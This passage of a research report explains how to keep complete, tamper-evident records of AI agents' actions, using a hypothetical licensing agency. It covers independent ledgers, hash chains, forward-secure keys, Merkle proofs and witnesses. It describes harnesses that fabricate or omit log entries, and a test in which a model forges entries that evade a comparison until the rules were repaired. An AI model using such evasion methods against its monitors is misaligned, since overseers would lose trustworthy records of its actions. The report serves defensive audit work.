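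The same models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so they could interpret the records well enough. But the share of citations they described as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share supported by anything besides the agent's own words. A successor's analysts could likewise reach the right account of what happened in March without realizing how little evidence supports it.

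### A second writer outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second writer outside the harness that keeps its own account of what the agent did, which they call the ledger. The second writer records activity in two places that a harness cannot avoid. A relay program between the harness and the model stores every request and reply, and a monitor on the machine logs every program that starts and every file that changes.

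Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Items that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the log, and items that appear only in the log were fabricated or rewritten.

| Test | Alterations found | False alarms on clean records |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exemptions named beforehand |
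| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules on two further harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence because the team committed to every comparison rule before the first run. The comparison found 19 of 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It also correctly reported missing items in 15 of the 84 clean records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

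The result on the DeepSeek records is less reliable because the team read some of them before extending the comparison's list of exemptions, which covers text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Without the additions, about a third of the clean records would have raised false alarms. An auditor working with an unfamiliar log format can expect a false alarm rate closer to that at first.

Zero false alarms could also mean the rules were too lax to catch anything. To rule this out, the team compared 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of other tasks, and the software flagged every one.

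They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record got past the original rules. The team made a one-line repair to the rules after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired version caught all of the second 50. Refusals in a log of licensing decisions read much alike, so a forger would have plenty of genuine text to reuse.

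A harness can also give the model false results. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the model traffic also contained the false result. The monitor on the machine had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs. A second writer that monitored only the model traffic would have missed it.

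### When one owner controls both accounts

These results assume that whoever runs the second writer is honest. At the licensing agency, the head who ordered the refusals is also in charge of the people who administer the harness and the ledger. The team's ledger is in a database that blocks edits and deletions, but anyone with access to the database's owner account can turn that protection off. If they then change both records in the same way, there is no discrepancy to find.

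Dai and colleagues tested only one check on such an owner, the model provider's copy of the calls. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider returned all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, it returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. The team fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, whereas a successor who arrives on 1 June would be asking for copies from March. There may be no copy at all if the agency's contract forbids the provider to keep data or the agency runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

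The comparison also skips the prompts that a harness writes, because no outside party observed who wrote them. It therefore would not detect a March instruction that a new head forged in a civil servant's name. Stored model traffic could show whether the harness sent that text in March, but not who issued it.

The test agents also all worked on short programming tasks. A licensing agent has to reach a case database, a mail system and perhaps other agents, and someone would have to monitor each of those connections.

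### Why a self-written log cannot prove completeness

A better log format would not remove the need for an outside account. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* for a simple model in which an auditor checks an organization's claims about its agents. An auditor can check such a claim only if four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version; the actions and period the claim covers; the records that would settle it and who writes each of them; and the rule for reaching a verdict.

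Suppose the licensing agency claims that a licensing officer approved every refusal its agents issued in March. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one refusal had no approval.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably cover every refusal, and each one had an approval.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

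Now suppose the auditor has only the agency's own log. Perhaps the agents issued 600 refusals in March, an officer approved each one, and the log lists them all. Or perhaps the agents then issued 40 more without approval, and the log omits those. The log is identical in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the extra 40 were issued, and "contradicted" would be wrong if they were not. A rule that never gives a false verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

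Signatures, hash chains and outsider-held checkpoints of the submitted log would not reveal the 40 missing entries, because all of these checks would still pass. They can show that the submitted log has not been altered, but showing that it is complete requires a record that the agency does not write. The same is true of approvals. If only the agency's own software logs that an officer approved a refusal, the log could look the same even if no officer did.

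Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If reliable records show a single refusal, perhaps that of application 20417, and a complete approval log outside the agency's control contains no approval for it, the claim must be false. To count all the unapproved refusals, the successor needs records that would have revealed every one.

The approval log has to be complete before a missing entry can show that an action was unapproved. In Zhao's example, an email's approval may have been in a log that was lost when a company moved its storage, so the right verdict is "undecidable". This protects people from a hostile successor, who could otherwise delete genuine approvals and present lawful refusals as crimes.

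The model also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That fits an outgoing head who wants to hide refusals, but not an incoming head who has taken over the log and wants to incriminate someone. In the second case, proof of a violation has to start from records the new head does not control. Zhao illustrates the method with constructed records and has not tested it on a running agent.

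### Capturing actions where the agent has to pass

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose recording agents whenever they call a model, call a tool, message another agent, write to memory or delegate work. An agent that did none of these things could not act. The recorders run outside the agents, keep their signing keys in a protected area of the processor, and never follow instructions in the material they record.

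The unlawful refusals could pass through all of these points. A supervising agent delegates the 40 files to a deciding agent. The harness calls the model with a prompt containing the list of names. The deciding agent calls a tool to set application 20417 to "refused", then messages a correspondence agent, which writes to the applicant. The deciding agent may also save a rule in memory to refuse anyone on the list who applies again. To hide even one refusal, someone would have to remove matching entries from several recorders.

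An instruction can disappear from an agent's working text when the harness condenses a long session into a summary. The record described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also includes each time the harness condenses, merges or rolls back the agent's memory.

Each HANSARD recorder numbers the entries on its own channel. If the tool-call recorder logs the refusal of application 20417 as entry 11,406 and someone drops that entry, 11,407 arrives directly after 11,405 and the gap raises an alarm. HANSARD makes it harder to hide the gap by renumbering because it chains the entries with hashes and continuously publishes checkpoints outside the system.

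Numbering records exposes omissions only on channels that have a recorder. An action taken through any other channel never receives a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence. Before the agents start work, the organization that deploys them therefore has to sign and publish a list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. A court can later distinguish records the organization never undertook to keep from records that have gone missing.

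Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but not built it. They concede that no arrangement inside one organization can defeat an owner who controls the recorders. Such an arrangement can at most make the owner's version conflict with records that other organizations hold.

Whether a recorder catches everything needs to be tested. *Mandato* (2026) presents a design for a relay that checks an agent's permissions and logs its tool calls. The planned test is to restart the relay and interrupt its supporting services, then count the calls that reached a tool without being logged. The target is zero, and any gap counts as a defect. The paper reports no results yet.

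### Which outside systems would hold a matching entry

The licensing agency does not need a purpose-built recorder for everything, because a refusal leaves traces in systems that exist for other reasons.

| Source | What it holds on application 20417 | What a comparison could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Time, recipient and hash of the refusal letter | A refusal that the log omits | The agency may run the gateway |
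| Payment processor | The application fee and any refund | An applicant who paid but has no logged decision | A payment does not identify the outcome |
| Authorization server, which issues permissions that a person has approved | The officer's approval, if there was one | A refusal that nobody approved | The agency's own staff may administer it |
| Model provider | The prompt and the reply | The list of 40 names | It may keep no copy, or keep it only briefly |
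| Applicant | The letter | A refusal missing from every official system | Someone has to find the applicant |

The mail gateway's records are the closest match to the log. If the gateway delivered 640 refusal letters in March and the log lists 600 refusals, 40 letters have no entry. The comparison should also run the other way, because a refusal that a new head forged into the March log would have no letter. If the agency instead sends no letter and lets the application lapse, the payment processor would still have a record of the fee.

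An investigation starts with a mismatch between records. In one of Zhao's examples, a gateway delivered four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's correctly signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also logged which program sent each message, its record could help determine which of these happened.

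Records can also match perfectly when there has been wrongdoing. If the agents logged all 40 refusals with a false legal reason, the letters and fees would still match the log. Only the prompt with the list of names, or the order behind it, would show that the agency had selected people by party.

Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent if another team runs it. That may be enough in a company where the dispute concerns one department, but not at the licensing agency, where every team answers to the same head. A government-wide mail service would be better, and a private payment company better still, although a government that has just seized power could pressure both.

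*Notarized Agents* (2026) strengthens such outside evidence by having the service that receives each action sign a receipt for it. In several rival schemes, the agent's operator holds the signing key, so the signatures are little help if the operator is the suspect. If the payment company signed receipts, a new head who took over the agency's servers still could not forge a refund from March. But valid receipts do not prove that no receipts are missing, for the same reason that a valid log does not prove that no entries are missing.

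### Cost, delay and unrecorded channels

Delay is the weakest objection to independent recording. The relay that Dai and colleagues used added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical call. Nian and colleagues built a tool that checks each tool call against a policy and signs an entry. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. At 1,000 actions a day, the tool would delay the licensing agency's work by about eight seconds in total. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that checks and logging took well under 0.2% of running time in a commercial product. All three teams measured their own software in small tests. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy system.

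Storage is also manageable. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs 1.08 times the space of the logs it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the 40 names could also leak from a second record. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or keeping only hashes of some content, but they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Zhao would have the second writer keep only the fields the verdict depends on. This suits the mail gateway, which needs the application number, the time and the hash of the letter, but not the applicant's file. It suits the record of model calls less well, since the list of names is itself the evidence there.

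Recorders also break down. If the agents keep working without one, the head of the agency can create a gap in the record by arranging an outage, but if they stop, the licensing service stops too. *Mandato* has the agents stop. That seems right for licence refusals, which can wait a day, but the choice would be harder in a hospital.

The objection that people can give orders through unrecorded channels has no full answer. In their GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness so that its software could connect only through the relay, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Such confinement can't stop the head of the agency from telephoning a technician, but the agency can make an unrecorded order useless on its own. Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a valid approval before it delivers a message. Under that rule, no refusal letter could leave through the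 gateway until a named officer had approved it, so the head would again need someone willing to approve it under their own name.

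## Making later changes to a log detectable

Suppose the licensing agency did log the refusal of application 20417 on 12 March. The entry then has to remain intact for eleven weeks under the head who ordered the refusal, and afterwards under a successor who may want to change it. Cryptography can make a later change or deletion detectable, and engineers call a log with this property tamper-evident. But no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey observed in 1998 in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Preventing it takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

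### The hash chain

In a hash chain, the software computes a link for each entry from the previous link and the entry itself:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first link starts from a fixed value, such as a string of zeros. Because every link includes the one before it, the last link depends on every entry in the log.

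Suppose the refusal is entry 11,406, and on 31 May an administrator changes its authority field from "office of the agency head" to "automatic rule". The links in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Link before the edit | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,405 | Request documents for application 20388 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 11,406 | Refuse application 20417 | 93ab | e05d |
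| 11,407 | Send the letter for application 20417 | 4f20 | b816 |
| 11,408 | Grant application 20391 | d7c9 | 30fa |

Each link in a chained log is computed from its entry and the previous link. When an administrator edits entry 11,406, the correct links change for that entry and every later one through entry 92,000, even though the later entries themselves are unchanged. If the administrator leaves the old links in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at the edited entry.

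The hash check works only if the same entry always produces the same bytes. Two programs may store the same fields in different orders, which would change the hash even though the content is identical. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agent logs, therefore prescribes one exact way to write out each entry before hashing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* does the same with a binary encoding. A successor who moves the log to a new database should keep the original bytes, or the whole chain may look broken.

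In both of these designs, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, so nothing in the chain covers the newest entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the last entry.

A larger problem is that computing the chain requires no secret. An administrator who holds the whole chain can edit entry 11,406, recompute the 80,595 links from there to the end and overwrite the old ones. This would take about four seconds at the *Agent Flight Recorder* prototype's speed of roughly 48 microseconds per entry. The new chain is valid, and a successor who first sees it on 1 June has nothing to compare it with. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI agents' DNA designs for biosecurity risks, acknowledges this limit in its own log. The same administrators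 control the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain catches accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by someone with full control.

Edits become much harder to hide once an outsider holds a link from the chain. A 32-byte copy of entry 31,000's link from 31 March would be enough to expose the edit to entry 11,406.

### Keys that the machine erases

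The software can also attach a message authentication code to each link, which is a tag computed with a secret key. Someone who can write to the log's storage but lacks the key cannot forge a tag. But the logging machine needs the key for every new entry, so a new head who takes over the machine can forge tags for March, just as with a signing key that never changes.

Forward-secure logging changes the key after every entry and erases the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, whose work on the subject dates from 1997, with first defining the property that such logs need. Schneier and Kelsey published a similar design in 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, presented it in a journal. In simplified form it works as follows:

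1. Before the first entry, the logging machine agrees on a random key, A_1, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. The logging machine writes entry 1, computes its link in the hash chain, and computes a tag from that link and A_1.
3. It immediately computes the next key, A_2 = H(A_1), and overwrites A_1.
4. It repeats the last two steps for each new entry, using the current key.

A hash function is practical to compute in only one direction, so A_2 does not reveal A_1. When the new head seizes the server on 1 June, the server holds the key for entry 92,001. To forge entry 11,406, the new head would need the key from 80,595 steps earlier, but has no practical way to go back even one step. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

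The design also derives a separate encryption key for each entry from the same sequence. Someone who seizes the server therefore can't read its March entries, including the list of 40 names, without keys from the trusted machine. The trusted machine can give an investigator the keys to only selected entries.

Anyone who kept the first key, A_1, can compute all the later keys, change entry 11,406 and give every entry a correct tag. If the agency's own computer department runs the trusted machine, the outgoing head can order it to rewrite the March entries, and the new head will inherit the same power on 1 June. Outsiders also can't verify that the logging machine erased its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey assume that it destroys them irretrievably, but a routine backup of the machine's memory could preserve them. Forward security is therefore a good defence against a newcomer who takes over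 an honestly run machine, but a poor one against the person who set it up.

Public-key signatures partly solve this problem. Ma and Tsudik describe an extension by Holt in which the machine signs with private keys that evolve in the same way, and anyone can check the signatures with public information. The verifier can then no longer forge entries, but whoever created the first private key still can.

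Entries written after the seizure have no protection, because the new controller can make the machine write anything. Schneier and Kelsey note that a careful attacker could log a fictitious attack hours after the real one. A new head could likewise stage a break-in on 3 June and blame it for damage to the March files.

Checking only the last tag can miss a forgery. Schneier and Kelsey let an outside reader send just the last link and its tag to the trusted machine, because the last link covers all the earlier ones. Ma and Tsudik found a way around this check. Suppose that on 1 June the new head edits entry 11,406 and recomputes the links, which takes no key. The old tags no longer match, but the new head leaves them unchanged and writes entry 92,001 with the current key. The tag on that entry is correct, so a parliamentary auditor who has only that tag checked will accept the forged log.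 The trusted machine detects the forgery when it receives the whole log and tests every tag.

Schneier and Kelsey presented evolving keys as a solution for machines that are rarely online, such as electronic wallets. With a fast, reliable connection, they would send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. The licensing agency needs evolving keys less than a wallet does, because it is online all day and the hashes of 1,000 entries come to 32 kilobytes. The keys are still useful for entries logged since the agency last sent something out.

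### Merkle trees and short proofs

Forward-secure designs assume that the logging machine was uncompromised until someone seized it, but at the licensing agency the suspect was in charge all along. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes instead that the log's operator may cheat from the first day. The operator has to publish checkpoints, signed hashes that each commit to the whole log at one moment. Outsiders can then demand proof that a certain entry is in the log, or that a newer checkpoint extends an older one without changing the earlier entries.

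With a hash chain, both proofs require every link in between. Crosby and Wallach shorten them with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that narrows to a single hash at the top. For a log of eight entries, the software builds the tree from the bottom up:

- **Bottom row:** it hashes each entry separately, which gives a1 to a8.
- **Second row:** it hashes neighbouring pairs together. This gives a12 (from a1 and a2), a34, a56 and a78.
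- **Third row:** it pairs the results again to get a1234 and a5678.
- **Top:** it hashes a1234 and a5678 together to get the root.

The root is only 32 bytes long but depends on all eight entries. A checkpoint is the root and the number of entries, signed by the operator.

#### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an applicant has a copy of entry 3 and a checkpoint from someone outside the agency. The agency sends the applicant an inclusion proof of three hashes: a4, a12 and a5678. The applicant's software then does the following:

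1. It hashes entry 3 to get a3.
2. It hashes a3 with a4 to get a34.
3. It hashes a12 with a34 to get a1234.
4. It hashes a1234 with a5678 and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two root hashes match, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form, because nobody has a practical way to find three substitute hashes that would combine with an altered entry to produce the same root.

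Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The agency writes 365,000 entries a year, which is less than 2^19 (524,288), so a proof for a full year's log needs at most 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach tested a much larger log of 80 million entries. Their proofs averaged 3,100 bytes, while a hash chain would have required an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. The difference is smaller at the agency's size, where a chain proof would average 5.8 megabytes. A successor who holds the full log could recompute a year's chain in under 20 seconds.

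The short proof helps most when someone should not see the full log. An applicant can check a single refusal without learning the other 39 names. To keep those names private, the software has to add random data to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the applicant could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry, hash the guess and check whether the result equals a4.

#### Proving that nobody rewrote the past

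A consistency proof connects two checkpoints. Suppose an outsider kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and now receives one for eight. The older tree had a1234 as its left half and only a56 in its right half, so its root was the hash of a1234 and a56. (This example leaves out the placeholder that Crosby and Wallach also hash for each empty branch.) The agency sends the hashes a1234, a56 and a78.

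The outsider first hashes a1234 with a56, which must give the older root. The outsider then hashes a56 with a78 to get a5678, and hashes a1234 with a5678, which must give the newer root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

If the agency changed entry 3 between the two checkpoints, the newer root depends on a different a1234. The second calculation then fails if the agency sends the original value, and the first fails if it sends the altered value. An outsider who holds a checkpoint from 31 March can use the same method to check the log of 31 May without reading any entries.

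These proofs only help if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will audit a checkpoint, the operator can tamper with the entries it covers, and the log is no longer tamper-evident. Auditors can check a random sample, since an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught eventually, but at least one auditor has to be honest. An operator can also show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs, so the people who hold checkpoints need a way to compare them.

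### Complete lists and lawful deletion

Inclusion proofs can show that the refusals a new head releases are genuine, but not that the release includes all 40 rather than a misleading selection. Crosby and Wallach extended their tree to expose such omissions.

The software labels each entry as it writes it, for example "ordered by the office of the agency head". It then marks every point in the tree above an entry with that label and includes the marks in the hashes. To answer a request for all entries with that label, the log's operator has to open every marked branch down to its entries, but may summarize an unmarked branch as a single hash. If the new head releases only 25 refusals, the reader will see marked branches left unopened.

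The operator has to choose the labels when setting up the log, and each label has to be accurate when the software writes it. If the March refusals had been labeled "automatic rule" from the start, a request for orders from the head's office would have missed them. A broader label such as "refused" is harder to falsify because the applicant's letter would contradict a false one. But the new head would then have to open all 640 refusals from March, which would give better evidence but expose more applicants.

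The same marks can show that a deletion followed the retention rules. Suppose the agency must keep every refusal but may discard routine document requests. It can replace a deleted branch with the branch's hash and mark, and an auditor can confirm from the mark that the branch contained no refusals. Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting all but one computer's entries from a log of four million. The operation took 14 seconds and left a tree 2.29% of the original size.

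A proof of this kind would have forced the officials in South Africa and at the CIA to state a disposal rule in advance and keep to it, but the proofs would be valid even if the rule were bad. Once the operator deletes a stretch of the log, it can no longer prove anything about a checkpoint from inside that stretch, so auditors have to finish with those checkpoints first.

### Cutting off the end or deleting the whole log

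Deleting the latest entries, which engineers call truncation, is harder to detect than an edit in the middle. As *BioFirewall* explains, every beginning of a valid chain is also valid, so a truncated log looks exactly like a complete log with fewer entries. If the outgoing head deletes everything from 12 March onwards, the first 11,000 entries still form a valid chain. Letters and fees from the missing weeks would soon reveal such a large deletion. The outgoing head could more easily blame a server fault if only the last hour before the handover were missing, when someone may have ordered the deletion of other files.

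Forward-secure tags do not reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of a log if each entry has its own tag. The tags on the remaining entries are still correct, and the trusted machine cannot check the number of entries against an expected total, because agents do not act at a fixed rate. Schneier and Kelsey partly solve this by closing the log with a final entry and erasing the last key. After that, nobody who seizes the logging machine can write a valid closing entry at an earlier point. An agency that closed its log every midnight and opened a new one would leave only the current day's entries exposed.

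Ma and Tsudik instead merge all the tags into one. After each entry, the software combines the new tag with a running tag and erases the separate one. On 31 May the running tag covers 92,000 entries. The version that covered only the first 11,000 no longer exists, and recreating it would require keys that the machine erased in March. The drawback is that a failed check doesn't show where the problem is. Tagging every entry separately avoids that, but in one earlier system it added 5% to storage and 40% to running time.

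Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their system, Nitro, logs the requests that programs make to the operating system. It keeps a running tag and occasionally saves a copy, so that an auditor can narrow down where tampering began. It must encrypt these copies, because an attacker who found an unencrypted copy from 11 March could delete everything after that date and replace the current tag with the old one.

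An owner who planned ahead could still defeat the running tag by copying the logging machine's complete state on 11 March, including the current key and tag, and restoring it on 31 May. The restored log would pass every test that relies only on the machine. Only an outsider who knew that the log had once been longer could expose her, so *BioFirewall* lets its verifier use a last hash and an entry count from elsewhere.

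If the whole log is deleted, the deletion can be detected only if someone outside knows that the log existed. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine registers each new log with the trusted machine and waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, the logging machine closes the log with an entry explaining why. An attacker therefore can't delete the log and claim that it never started properly. A checkpoint held outside the agency provides more information because it includes the number of entries. The successor would know that 92,000 entries had existed on 31 May, but would need a copy of them to learn what they contained.

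### Wrong timestamps

Hashes fix the order of entries but don't prove when they were written. Although Sharif's format forbids backdating, its verification step checks only that no entry has an earlier time than the one before it. Someone who controls the machine's clock could write an entire false log on the night of 31 May, with times running from 1 March, and it would pass verification.

An outside timestamp prevents backdating. A timestamping authority receives a hash of the data, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, adds such a timestamp to each sealed session. The timestamp proves that the data existed by that time, so someone who forges an instruction on 1 June can't obtain a genuine timestamp from March for it. The timestamp does not show how much earlier someone created the data, but that matters little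 against a forger who needs a document to look old.

Regular checkpoints can show that an entry was added after one date and before another. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing one after each round in a medium such as a newspaper. If the agency published one every midnight, and the checkpoint for 11 March covered 11,000 entries and the next covered 12,000, then entry 11,406 must have been added on 12 March. A new head could append an instruction on 1 June and date it 12 March, but it would be entry 92,001 or later, outside the range for 12 March. Daily checkpoints would not reveal a false time within the same day.

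| Construction | Edited entry | End cut off | Whole log deleted | False date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the owner holds | Detected only if the editor can't recompute the links | Not detected | Not detected | Detected only if times run backwards |
| Forward-secure tags, one per entry | Detected for entries from before the seizure | Detected only if someone had closed the log | Detected if the trusted machine registered the log | Detected only if times run backwards |
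| Forward-secure running tag | Detected for entries from before the seizure | Detected unless someone saved an older tag | Detected if the trusted machine registered the log | Detected only if times run backwards |
| Chain or Merkle tree with checkpoints outside | Detected for entries that a checkpoint covers | Detected back to the last checkpoint | Detected | Detected to within one interval between checkpoints |

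The two forward-secure rows assume that nobody with a motive to forge kept the first key. The last row assumes that the owner can't replace the outside checkpoints. If the agency issues one checkpoint a day, up to 1,000 recent entries have no outside protection, and issuing one an hour reduces that to about 42.

### Speed, storage and lost entries

The agency writes about one entry every 86 seconds, far below what these systems can handle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one core of a desktop processor from the 2000s, so it could have processed a year of the agency's entries in three and a half minutes. Signing the checkpoints took 83% of the processing time, and moving that work elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 entries a second. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a 14-gigabyte log.

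Newer software is faster. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that Tessera, an open-source library for building Merkle-tree logs, handles more than 10,000 entries a second on ordinary file storage. Its best-known use is in public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Existing certificate logs receive only about 300 entries a second, according to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*. *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera* (Boneff and Ng, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 18,000 requests a second, depending on the storage system and budget.

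For agent logs, *Agent Flight Recorder* needed a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Most of the extra storage came from its more detailed entries, and the chain and tree added only about 36 bytes. A year of the agency's entries would take up 187 megabytes. These figures come mostly from synthetic entries, and long prompts, such as a list of 40 applicants with their files, would need more space.

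A second writer that monitors the machine itself can struggle with load, because a busy server can generate operating-system events far faster than an agent makes decisions. In seven stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost 31% to 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Nitro was also 10 to 25 times more efficient than existing systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times more efficient in everyday programs such as a web browser.

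Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper detection, raised the share of entries it lost from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. Adding protection to an existing logger may therefore cause more evidence to be lost than it secures, at least on an overloaded machine. An administrator could also create a gap on a chosen day by running a demanding program on the same server, and a successor couldn't distinguish those losses from accidental ones.

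## Outside witnesses that stop an owner from rewriting a whole log

An owner who holds every copy of a tamper-evident log can still rewrite it. *Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about an open-source logging tool for agents, gives the example of an owner who deletes one day's embarrassing records and recomputes the hash chain. An outsider who holds a checkpoint can expose the deletion, but one outsider is not enough if the owner can show other people a different log.

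### Two logs that both pass inspection

Suppose the outgoing head of the licensing agency keeps two logs from 12 March onwards. One contains the 40 refusals. The other replaces them with 40 invented document requests, so both end at 92,000 entries. The applicant in case 20417, who has a refusal letter, receives an inclusion proof from the true log, and a parliamentary auditor receives the false log. Engineers call this a split view, and every hash and signature is correct for both readers.

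The tampering tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* included ten such forks. The hash chain and Merkle tree didn't detect any of them, because each branch was a valid log. But all ten failed to match the hashes the experimenters had already published from the original log.

The applicant and the auditor could discover the split by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover 92,000 entries but have different root hashes, the agency has signed two histories, and anyone can verify that. If the sizes differ, the two readers need a consistency proof from the agency, which cannot produce one. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) points out that a cheating log operator may not answer, which leaves no tangible evidence of malice.

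Computer scientists call this kind of comparison between users gossip. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) found almost no gossip protocol in real use, probably because the proposals required changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain. The paper proposed that a small group of witnesses do the comparing instead. This idea builds on *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), which reports adding witness signatures to Google's software for certificate logs.

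### How a witness countersigns a checkpoint

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a technical specification, describes the exchange between a log and a witness. Suppose a witness last countersigned the agency's log at 11 p.m. on 31 May, when it had 91,958 entries, and the log reaches 92,000 by midnight.

1. The agency signs a checkpoint for 92,000 entries. It sends this to the witness with the earlier size, 91,958, and a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes.
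2. The witness checks the signature against the public key it has on file for that log.
3. The witness checks that 91,958 is the size it last countersigned. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has.
4. The witness verifies the consistency proof, which shows whether the first 91,958 entries are unchanged. If the proof fails, the witness refuses and may keep the request as evidence.
5. The witness saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its own signature, with the time.
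6. The auditor, who has the witnesses' public keys, accepts the checkpoint only if enough of them have signed it.

The witness must perform the comparison in step 3 and the saving in step 5 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise a slow request could overwrite a newer checkpoint with an older one, and the agency could then replace the entries in between.

According to *tlog cosignature*, the specification for these signatures, a countersignature means that this was the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen at that time. Another witness may have seen a different version, so the auditor needs several signatures. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting logs, while a dishonest witness may sign both. If there are n witnesses and f of them are dishonest, the owner can collect at most n + f signatures for the two versions together. If readers demand k signatures,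 the owner needs 2k. A split view is therefore impossible when

2k > n + f

If a checkpoint needs signatures from three of five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to allow a split view. Requiring four signatures protects against two dishonest witnesses, but then no checkpoint can pass if two witnesses are offline. The applicant and the auditor must also rely on the same five witnesses, because if each trusts a separate group, the agency can show each group a different log.

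The witness receives only a hash and a count, so it never learns the 40 names and can't confirm that any entry is true. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for private logs with outside witnesses, adds that countersignatures do not show that a log is its owner's only one. The agency could run a second log under another name and have witnesses countersign that too. It should publish the name and key of its official log before the agents start work.

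The witness protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint, while Mih recommends keeping them all. Mih's recommendation suits a successor better. The checkpoint from 31 May fixes the content of entry 11,406, but the successor also needs the checkpoints from 11 and 12 March to show when the agency added the entry.

### What Certificate Transparency caught

The longest test of public logs comes from website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a web address. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, which could have let them impersonate websites. Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle-tree logs, and each log's operator returns a signed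 receipt promising to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The main browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs.

The logs have exposed serious misconduct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case of Symantec, which issued unauthorized certificates that outsiders found in the logs. Browser makers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities since the system began.

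But publishing a log does not help if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells certificate monitoring to others, learned of them only in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports three failures. The company's monitoring system could not raise alerts for certificates of this type, its staff could not keep up with the volume of alerts, and it had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

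### How certificate logs failed

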